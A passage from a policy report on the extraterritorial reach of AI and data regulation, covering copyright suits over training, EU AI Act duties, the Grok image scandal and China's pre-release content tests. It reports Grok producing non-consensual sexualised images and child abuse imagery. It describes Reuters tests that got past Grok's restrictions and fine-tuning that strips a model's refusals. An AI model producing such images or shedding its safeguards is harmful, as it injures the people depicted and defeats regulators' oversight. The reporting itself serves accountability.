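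The court had to apply each part of the test to a sale in China. For foreseeability, it said that probable effects were enough, so the Commission did not have to prove that any European buyer had been denied a particular laptop. The effect was immediate because Intel aimed to keep Lenovo notebooks with AMD chips off sale everywhere, including Europe. Lenovo had also postponed the worldwide launch of some models, which the evidence showed it had planned to sell in a region covering Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Intel suggested that all of them might have been meant for countries in that region outside the EEA, but the lower court had dismissed this as speculation.

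The requirement of a substantial effect was the most difficult to apply. Intel argued that the Lenovo deals affected very few products. The court replied that the Commission could consider Intel's conduct as a whole because the deals belonged to a single strategy to keep AMD out of the main sales channels. Otherwise, a company could divide one campaign into pieces, each too small for the EU to pursue. But this reasoning makes the requirement easy to meet whenever a dominant company has a worldwide plan. Advocate General Wahl, the court's adviser in the case, had concluded that the lower court was wrong to accept jurisdiction over the Lenovo deals.

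The Commission could also get the evidence. In July 2005 its officials inspected Intel's premises in Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, and those of several of its customers. Intel's European offices thus helped the Commission investigate a strategy that Intel carried out partly in China.

The legal test held up, but the fine shrank. The 2017 judgment sent the case back to the lower court because of errors over the rebates, and in 2022 that court annulled much of the original decision. The Commission then imposed a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions alone. The lower court upheld that decision in December 2025 but cut the fine to €237.1 million, less than a quarter of the 2009 figure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025). The court reduced the fine partly because relatively few computers were involved, though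 the small scale of the payments had not stopped the EU from acting. The ruling came 25 years after AMD first complained.

*Intel* settles what international law allows the EU to do in competition cases. In other areas, officials still need a law whose terms cover the effects of conduct abroad. The EU treaty bans abuse of a dominant position "within the internal market", so harm to that market is part of the offence wherever the company acted. The AI Act's duties on models begin when a developer places a model on the Union market, so it would be harder to argue from effects if, for example, an AI agent escaped from a laboratory abroad.

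### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI uses web crawlers to copy pictures of faces from public websites into a database. Its customers, mainly police forces, upload a photograph of someone to find other pictures of that person. The database includes pictures of many Europeans who have never heard of the company.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a company with no office in Europe if the company handles personal data to monitor how people there behave. On that basis, the data-protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not obeyed its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The penalties total almost €96 million.

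The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview appealed and won in October 2023. According to DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025), the tribunal found that the law did not cover Clearview's activities because the company worked only for law enforcement and national security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and for their contractors.

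The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025 in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the law's exemption for state activities such as national security protects governments' own powers, and that a private company doesn't gain it by selling to a foreign police force. It also held that monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting people's data for later use, even if nobody is watching a particular person at the time. The Information Commissioner therefore had jurisdiction, although Clearview could still contest the fine itself. In December 2025 the tribunal allowed Clearview to appeal the jurisdiction ruling to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

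None of the EU authorities that fined Clearview was known to have collected the money by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Clearview says it has no place of business and no customers in the EU and regards the Dutch fine as unenforceable. A regulator with no Clearview assets to seize at home would have to ask an American court for help, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. The authorities also can't threaten to exclude Clearview from the European market, because it has already left.

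Regulators did have power over Clearview's European customers. In 2021 Sweden's data-protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview unlawfully. Such fines can close a market to a seller outside the regulator's reach, but they give the seller no reason to delete anyone's photograph.

In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed to stop giving most private companies anywhere in the United States access to its database. Illinois has fewer people than the Netherlands, but its courts could enforce an order against an American company. The European fines totaled many times more than Clearview had reason to expect it would pay.

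### How much of a link is enough

In all three cases, companies and governments objected that a regulator was taking over decisions that belonged to another state. The airlines said that the EU was charging for flight through American airspace. Intel warned that several competition authorities would claim jurisdiction over the same deal and punish it twice. Clearview's customers were foreign governments, and a British order to delete photographs could remove evidence that police in another country wanted to search.

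The courts replied each time by pointing to a link with the regulator's territory: a plane on a European runway, a laptop missing from European shops, or a person in Britain whose face is in Clearview's database. This reply is sound, though limited. International law has never restricted states to regulating events that begin and end inside their borders, and other countries make similar claims. American courts, for example, have applied US competition law to foreign cartels since the 1940s.

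But a link that justifies one state's claim to regulate conduct doesn't exclude another's. Canada could charge for the same fuel, and China could investigate the same chip deal. International law has no general rule for deciding which government should yield, so they have to settle the conflict by negotiation or pressure. The proposed deduction for CORSIA payments is an example of negotiation, and the American act of 2011 is an example of pressure.

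A link is also a poor guide to whether the company will obey. Clearview's link to Britain is quite direct, since it collects pictures of people who live there, but the regulator has no market access to withhold from it. Intel's Lenovo deals were linked to Europe less directly, but Intel had offices, customers and revenue there. A frontier developer that sells in Europe is in Intel's position, while one that stays out can behave much more like Clearview, even if its training data came from European websites.

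The home governments of developers that sell in Europe may object on their behalf, and American officials have already pressed the EU over its enforcement against AI companies. The airline dispute suggests that such pressure works best when a rule costs the home country's companies money on activity that takes place largely outside Europe. An order to filter a chatbot's answers in France is less likely to provoke a trade threat than a European condition on a training run in Texas.

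## Pretraining: the EU's training duties and Getty Images v Stability AI

Frontier developers do most of their pretraining in American or Chinese data centres, often months before anyone can buy the model. Four of the AI Act's duties still concern this stage: the copyright policy, the summary of training data, the notice of very large training runs and the assessment of risks. The Commission's power to enforce these duties depends largely on the developer selling the model in Europe. Copyright owners have challenged training more directly by suing over it, with mixed results.

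### Copyright rules for data gathered elsewhere

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large collections. Copyright owners can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Article 53 of the AI Act requires a developer's copyright policy to cover, in particular, how the developer finds and respects these opt-outs.

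Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the developer must apply its copyright policy throughout the model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run and excludes smaller experimental runs before it. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

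A developer that ignores an opt-out when training in Texas may break no American law, because American copyright law has no equivalent rule and courts there decide case by case whether training is fair use. But Recital 106 of the Act's preamble applies the copyright duty to every developer selling in the Union "regardless of the jurisdiction" where it did the copying. The aim is to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under laxer rules.

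Lawyers disagree about whether the recital achieves this. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone makes a copy normally decides whether the copy is lawful. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) contrasts this with the AI Act, which regulates any model available to users in the EU and tries to extend its rules to training done elsewhere. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), Quintais thinks the recital adds more confusion than clarity.

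Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If that law doesn't cover copying in Texas, the policy need not cover it either. A recital can help to interpret an article, but it can't add a duty to it.

The opposite reading also has good support. Developers do nearly all large-scale pretraining outside the EU, so the duty to respect opt-outs would have very little effect if it covered only training inside the EU. The airline judgment also supports the Commission, because the Court of Justice let the EU set a condition for doing business in its territory and measure compliance partly by events elsewhere. On this view, the Act sets a condition for selling a model in Europe and doesn't treat training it in Texas as copyright infringement. This seems the stronger reading, but the Court has not ruled on it.

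The public summary raises fewer legal doubts, because the developer publishes it when it sells the model. The developer fills in a European Commission template from July 2025, listing the main datasets and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. A newspaper can see whether its site is on the list, but not which articles the developer copied. Developers of open models are not exempt from the summary or the copyright policy. The Commission reasons that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data.

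### Notice of a large run

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips for a large run well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total operations before pretraining starts, and to keep monitoring the total if the estimate falls below the threshold. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explains the method. A developer that doesn't notify risks a fine, and the Commission can place the model in the top tier on its own initiative.

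A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The argument can't rely on safeguards that the developer has added or plans to add, and the developer must meet the top-tier duties while the Commission considers it.

Officials learn from the notice, possibly months before a release, that a large run is coming, but they learn little about what the model will be able to do. The threshold is also low by current standards. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the notice does little to help officials distinguish one new frontier model from another.

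### A promise to stop

According to the AI Act's preamble, developers of top-tier models should carry out their Article 55 duties on systemic risk throughout the model's lifecycle. Under Measure 1.2 of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, companies that sign the Code run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, such as an amount of training computation or a stage of development. They carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

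Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If a signatory found signs of a dangerous ability during pretraining and judged the risk unacceptable, it would have to add safeguards before continuing, or stop the run.

The promise leaves the developer a lot of discretion, because the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. Tests during pretraining can also miss abilities that become visible only after developers fine-tune the model and connect it to tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with Article 55, but it contains no explicit rule about stopping a training run.

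### When the duties take effect

The Act places these duties on "providers", and a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model by developing it and placing it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their release. On a literal reading, then, a model still in training is not yet a general-purpose model and its developer is not yet a provider. But Article 52 clearly provides for notice before training ends, which would make no sense if every duty began only when the model was placed on the market. The Commission deals with this tension by treating the large pretraining run and everything after it as part of a single model's lifecycle.

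Suppose a developer starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations in Texas in January and plans to sell the model in Europe in October. It must notify the Commission by mid-January, or earlier if it knew the size of the run earlier. If it has signed the Code, it must confirm its safety framework within four weeks of the notice. Its copyright policy should apply from the start of the run. The training summary and technical records don't have to be ready until October.

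In February the developer ignores the opt-outs of several European newspapers. Officials in Brussels are unlikely to find out, and they would have trouble acting against a company that might still cancel its European launch. Once the model goes on sale in October, the Commission can treat the February copying as a breach and impose a fine. If the developer cancels the launch in September, the copying probably has no consequences under the Act. The notice is the only duty with a firm deadline during training, and a developer that never sells the model could argue that it didn't owe even that because it never became a provider.

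A company that decides late to enter Europe can still write its technical records and publish a summary, but it can't remove newspaper articles from a trained model. The Commission accepts this for models that were on sale before August 2025 and doesn't require their developers to retrain them to undo past copying, but developers of newer models have no such relief. The copyright duty is therefore the one most likely to affect decisions made before a training run starts.

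### Getty Images v Stability AI

Stability AI, a London company, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued in the High Court in London, alleging that Stability had trained the model on millions of Getty's pictures without permission.

Getty's claim about training failed because British copyright law covers copying in the United Kingdom, and by the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there, according to the case summary *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. Stability had its headquarters in London, where the court sat, but the claim depended on where the training took place. Getty abandoned it, along with a claim about the images that the model produced. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later formally dismissed both claims, noting that Getty had pursued them as far as closing submissions, the law firm CMS reports.

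Getty was left with an older rule against importing or dealing in "infringing copies". An article made abroad, such as a pirated record, counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Like the process rules for pork and cosmetics, this rule applies domestic standards to foreign production when the product arrives. Getty argued that producing Stable Diffusion's weights in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright, so importing them was unlawful (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

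The judge rejected this on 4 November 2025. She accepted that a model can in principle be an "article" under the law, but held that it must contain a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. During training, a computer copies each picture temporarily and uses it to adjust the weights slightly. Adde notes that, on the evidence, the weights of Stable Diffusion never contained Getty's pictures. Getty had not claimed otherwise, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. California can ban pork because of how the sow was kept, even if the meat shows no trace of it, but on this reading British copyright law can be used against a model only if the copied work is still in it.

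Getty has permission to appeal, and the main question is whether a model must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. The judge's reasons include that the point is a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and that it could affect other intangible articles, such as software, according to Chambers and Partners' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal*. IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that she refused Stability permission to appeal a more limited finding on trade marks, so Stability would have to ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

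If Getty wins, British law will reach training abroad when the resulting weights enter the UK. That would matter most for developers that publish their weights, as Stability did. A company that keeps its weights on American servers and sells access over the internet could argue that it has not imported them.

### Looking for copies inside the model

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued over nine well-known songs, whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was legally copying, even though the text existed only as numbers spread across the weights.

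OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. The court held that the exception covers the copying needed to analyse a text but not a lasting copy in the finished model, which does not serve analysis and harms the songwriters' ability to earn from their work. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics the model produced. The judgment could still be appealed.

The two courts disagree less than it seems, because Getty never alleged that the weights contained its pictures, whereas GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics. Language models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, and the lyrics of a hit song appear on hundreds of websites. Most newspaper articles aren't copied that widely, so most publishers would struggle to produce similar evidence.

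The Munich approach is attractive to a foreign regulator because it makes the place of training much less important. If the model itself is a copy, a company that loads it onto a server in Germany makes another copy there, wherever it trained the model. A court can then examine a finished product instead of a process in another country. The remedy could also affect training, because a filter on answers would keep the lyrics from users but leave the copy in the weights, and a developer can reliably remove that copy only by retraining without the lyrics. The approach covers only memorised works, though, and developers can reduce memorisation in new models by deleting duplicates from the training data.

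### Like Company v Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, says that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, two of them about training, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*.

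When the Court heard the case in March 2026, Google accepted that Hungarian law applied, since Like Company was asking for protection in Hungary. But it argued that Hungarian law could not reach the place where the training happened, according to IE-Forum's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright*. Accepting this argument would deprive Recital 106 of much of its effect.

The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the training questions because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The press publishers' right also covers only online uses, and he did not regard training as one. He also said that the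 exception for text and data mining generally allows training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that a developer still needs lawful access, so it can't take material from pirate sites.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) has a separate section on training outside the EU, but Szpunar warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the judges. If they follow his advice to leave the training questions unanswered, the Court will not settle whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, and developers will be able to keep contesting Recital 106.

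The opinion suggests that, if the rule applied, Europe would require developers to respect opt-outs and avoid pirated sources, but not to license everything they train on. Meeting those conditions everywhere would be far cheaper than licensing all their training data.

### One run for every market

Pretraining is hard to split by market because each adjustment to the weights builds on all the earlier ones, so no part of the finished model corresponds to the French newspapers or the German song lyrics. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that suppress particular material after training, but these methods can't yet guarantee that the material is gone. A developer that wants a model without certain data therefore has to exclude the data before training.

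The invented developer from the start of the report earned $4 billion a year in profit from a foreign market. Suppose a pretraining run costs it $2 billion, and leaving out every page with a European opt-out would make the model slightly worse and lose $300 million in sales worldwide. A second run, to train a separate model for customers outside Europe, would cost far more than $300 million and use chips that could be training the next model. Training one model under European rules is cheaper, so customers in Brazil also get a model that respects French opt-outs.

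If the rule excluded so much data that the loss passed $2 billion, a separate European run would be cheaper, and the rule would no longer affect customers elsewhere. As runs become more expensive, the EU can set costlier conditions before developers split their production. However, developers may already be able to split it more cheaply by selling Europeans an older or smaller model that meets the conditions and keeping their newest one for other markets.

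A developer might try to avoid the EU's duties on a large model's training run by selling only a smaller model in Europe. The small model can be trained on the large one's answers, a technique known as distillation. The European Commission has partly anticipated this by deliberately reading "model" broadly and counting the developer's later work on a pretrained model as part of the same lifecycle. On that reading, the duties on the large run would probably still apply when only the small model is sold in Europe.

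There is little evidence that the Act has changed pretraining worldwide. OpenAI began letting websites everywhere block its crawler in 2023, two years before the copyright duty applied. The 2019 directive, lawsuits in the United States and complaints from publishers could each explain that decision at least as well as the Act.

### Ways to avoid the conditions

Training outside Europe protects a developer against a copyright suit like Getty's, but not necessarily against the AI Act, which applies when the model is sold in the EU. To avoid the Act's duties, a developer has to keep the model off the EU market, either permanently or for a few months while it launches elsewhere. A delay gives it time to prepare its records and see how strictly the Commission is enforcing the rules, but it must still meet the duties when it launches in the EU.

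Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, count distance from the European market as a form of "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They compare it with how seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops. Some producers altered plants with radiation and chemicals instead, which gave the crops similar qualities but kept them outside the rules. They acknowledge that company avoidance of the AI Act in these ways is little documented so far, so their argument rests largely on such precedents.

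A developer might also leave the selling to another company. Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Brazilian firm, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in Portugal. The European Commission would treat the American developer as the provider, even though it sold nothing in Europe. If the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the Union, the Brazilian firm becomes the provider. It would then be responsible for a copyright policy covering training it had no part in, and would have good reason to choose a different model. This puts pressure on a customer when the supplier is out of reach, as the fine on the Swedish police for using Clearview did.

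### What officials can check and what developers would give up

The Commission can compare a developer's reported computation with the number of chips in a data centre and their likely running time, which should expose a large understatement. Checking the training data is much harder. According to the preamble, the AI Office should monitor whether a developer has a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without examining the data work by work.

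Private claimants have had the same problem. Getty had no evidence of training in Britain, and Like Company had none that Google had trained on its articles. Only GEMA overcame the problem, because it could find the evidence in ChatGPT's answers.

American courts have stronger tools. In a lawsuit by authors, Anthropic had to disclose internal records, which showed that it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the files. European authorities would have found it hard to get this result, which, as with Clearview in the Illinois courts, was won by a claimant in the developer's home country.

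The sanction is strong enough to make developers comply with the cheaper duties. Notifying the Commission costs almost nothing compared with the possible fine for failing to do so. The public summary costs more than the paperwork alone, because publishers can use its list of domains to decide whom to sue, including in the United States. Respecting opt-outs probably costs far less than losing European customers, as long as most publishers don't opt out.

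Stopping a training run for several months would cost far more, as would the research delay that the hypothetical developer refused. If the Commission considered a risk unacceptable and the developer disagreed, the Commission could keep the model off the European market. The developer could accept that and finish the run in Texas. Europeans would then have some protection from misuse of the model, but none from an accident in the laboratory.

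## Fine-tuning: Grok's image tools and China's content tests

Anyone with an account can observe a chatbot's behaviour, but not the training run behind it. Developers shape much of that behaviour after pretraining, either by fine-tuning the model or by adding filters around it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects are present wherever those weights are used. Developers can set filters country by country, because a user's internet address usually shows roughly where the user is. From outside, a refusal looks the same whichever method produced it.

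Because both methods require few resources, a foreign regulator can get a change quickly, but the developer can just as easily limit it to that regulator's territory or reverse it later. In January 2026, several governments tried at once to change the Grok chatbot's behaviour.

### What xAI changed, and where

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXSI. People use it through a separate website and app or by addressing its account in public posts on Musk's social network X. In summer 2025, xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content (Euronews, 2026). In December, it opened image generation and editing to all users, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results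 on X.

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images showed child sexual abuse.

By 6 January, Britain's technology secretary was demanding that X deal with the problem urgently (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia blocked Grok over explicit images on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later, making them the first two countries to do so (Berry, 2026). The Philippines blocked it on 15 or 16 January.

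X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, but TechSpot noted that this only stopped free users from editing through public replies. They could still edit pictures on the desktop site, and the separate app had not changed. On 14 January X announced two further restrictions, quoted in Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026). Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user. X would also stop users from generating such images of real people, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". TechSpot reported that these included the United Kingdom.

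*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that the editing block was worldwide, and the Philippine student newspaper FEU Advocate quotes a version of the statement that includes "globally". The limit on generating images depended on local law. xAI went further in the Philippines, promising to remove image manipulation "specifically for the local market", according to an official statement quoted by Black Belt News Network.

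The three blocks ended soon afterwards. The Philippines restored access on 21 January after several agencies carried out a technical assessment (Darang, *Philippines lifts ban on xAI’s Grok after corrective actions*, 2026). Malaysia did so on 23 January after meeting X's representatives (Daily Tribune, *Malaysia lifts Grok ban*, 2026). Indonesia followed on 1 February, on conditions and under supervision (Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026).

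X announced its main restrictions four days after the first block, but the blocks may not have been the main reason. British, EU and Californian officials were pressing the company in the same week, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

### Testing the promise

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and the United Kingdom then tested the new limits by giving Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asking for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The chatbot was still producing such images even though Grok's public account on X had largely stopped. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

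The published figures can't be used to judge how well the British restriction worked, because the reporters did not ask for nudity and the figures don't separate the two countries. But a London reporter obtained pictures of a colleague in a bikini after telling Grok that they would humiliate him. The fall from 82% to 67% might reflect an unannounced adjustment or different requests, and the company didn't answer questions about it. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June.

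The rivals' refusals suggest that such safeguards were technically feasible. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. SpaceXSI says it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. If Virginia is right, complying mainly meant losing users, and a company would want to limit that loss to countries that insisted.

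### Investigations that are still open

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which mainly covers content that users share with one another or find through a search. The Act therefore applied to images shared on X. On 3 February, however, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images made by the separate Grok service, because the Act generally does not cover pictures that only the requester sees.

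Ofcom could check for itself what Grok would do, without relying on the company's account. It sent X legally binding requests for information, and its researchers examined X and Grok in February and March using Ofcom's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no findings yet. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

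The UK's privacy regulator opened an investigation on 3 February that covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether the companies used personal data lawfully.

The EU's case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X had done so before adding Grok's functions in the EU. The Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X had kept adjusting its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that X must also keep internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026.

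Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. A regulator relying on those reports would have learned nothing about the problem. The Commission had not announced an outcome by 3 December, the day after the AI Act's ban on such image tools took effect.

French prosecutors have gone furthest against the companies' managers. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April, and in May the prosecutor asked investigating judges to place Musk, xAI and X under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). As with Intel, officials had premises to search because the company had a European office.

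Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Before that, SpaceX had told investors that Grok-related legal risks exceeded €460 million, Clubic reported. That total doesn't show how much of the risk came from abroad.

British law also makes it attractive to comply in one country only. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that Ofcom can seek a court order to cut off a service only while the service is breaking the law. A site that blocks British users is no longer in breach, and an unpaid fine alone isn't grounds for an order. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, suggested that Parliament change both rules.

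### China's test before release

China's regulators set a test that a chatbot must pass before the public can use it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to that public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of the state. When a provider finds illegal output, it must correct it by measures such as further training of the model (fine-tuning). Services able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

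TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, described how to do the assessment and listed 31 risks in five groups. Eight were about breaches of core socialist values, nine were about discrimination, five were about commercial misconduct, and seven were about the rights of individuals, including rights over their own image. The last two were about accuracy and reliability in specialised services such as medicine. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025 and kept much the same tests.

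The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more. A third holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and the political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample.

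With samples of 300, a model can answer up to 15 forbidden questions and refuse up to 15 permitted ones and still pass. The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a crude filter that rejects every mention of politics. Companies are advised to refresh the questions every month, partly because a model can learn a fixed set of answers. A 90% pass mark is less suitable for images of child abuse, where even a rare failure is serious.

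Chinese firms answer to authorities in their home country, who can close a company's main business and question its staff. Ofcom can't do either to xAI. Companies test their own models before registering them, and the Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials then put their own questions to the models.

### What researchers found in Chinese models

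Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 politically sensitive questions to four Chinese and five American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They refused more than the American models even in English, so training on text from China's censored internet can't easily explain the whole gap. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the 2023 rules from that of older habits, since Chinese internet companies had already been censoring their users for many years.

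The American software company Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's R1 model, published in January 2025, with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China (*1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, 2025). R1 refused about 85% of them. This rate is weak evidence of how often R1 refuses in ordinary use, because Promptfoo chose the prompts to provoke refusals. Promptfoo also found that rewording a question often got an answer.

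DeepSeek's own app also had a filter that could delete an answer while the user was reading it. People who ran R1 on their own computers avoided the filter but still got refusals, because DeepSeek had trained that behavior into the weights, so a Chinese content rule affected users in countries with no such rule. DeepSeek could have trained a separate version for foreigners, but it published one model for everyone.

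Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 in February 2025 to remove its censorship. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics, collected 40,000 prompts on them in several languages and fine-tuned the model on factual answers. Perplexity reported that the new version, R1 1776, answered freely on a test of more than 1,000 examples and reasoned as well as before. Once a developer has published a model's weights, other companies can undo a regulator's condition.

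However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examines a smaller model retrained in the same way as Perplexity's. That model resisted attempts to draw out censored answers, but a compressed copy, with the weights stored less precisely to save memory, again gave refusals in line with the Chinese government's position. The retraining seems to have covered up the censorship without fully removing it. The smaller model was originally Meta's Llama, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so an American model had picked up Chinese censorship through fine-tuning.

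### What a foreign regulator could copy

A government without a frontier developer could copy much of China's testing method. It could publish a list of risks, keep its own changing bank of questions, and admit only chatbots that pass. It would need testers who know the local languages and law, but it would not need access to a foreign developer's laboratory. The limit on unnecessary refusals is also worth copying, because companies that face fines for bad answers have a reason to refuse too much.

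China's Interim Measures already apply to foreign services, and the authorities can order technical measures against those that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Foreign companies selling other products in China have mostly used local models instead of adapting their own. Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China. Tesla, whose American cars offer Grok, chose models from DeepSeek and ByteDance for a voice assistant in its Chinese cars. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so there is little evidence on whether a leading American developer would fine-tune a model to pass a foreign political test.

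### The one-third threshold

A foreign regulator also has to decide who is responsible when one company alters another's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company making the change becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the change uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Its duties, such as documentation and a summary of the new training data, then cover only the modification. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate how much computation trained it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The threshold doesn't matter when a developer fine-tunes its own model, so xAI remains responsible for every version of Grok that it makes.

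Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and published the weights. A firm in Tallinn wants a version that never refuses, so it prepares 40,000 sample answers of about 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) each and trains the model on them three times, for a total of 120 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token, the fine-tuning takes about 7 × 10^19 operations. The threshold of 10^25 operations is about 140,000 times as high.

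The firm has therefore removed the model's refusals without becoming its provider, so it doesn't have to publish a summary of its training data or assess, as a model provider, what people might do with the modified model. If it builds an app on the model, it becomes the provider of an AI system, and the ban on sexual deepfake tools applies to the app. The original developer still has to assess the risks of the model it published, perhaps including how easily others can remove the safeguards.

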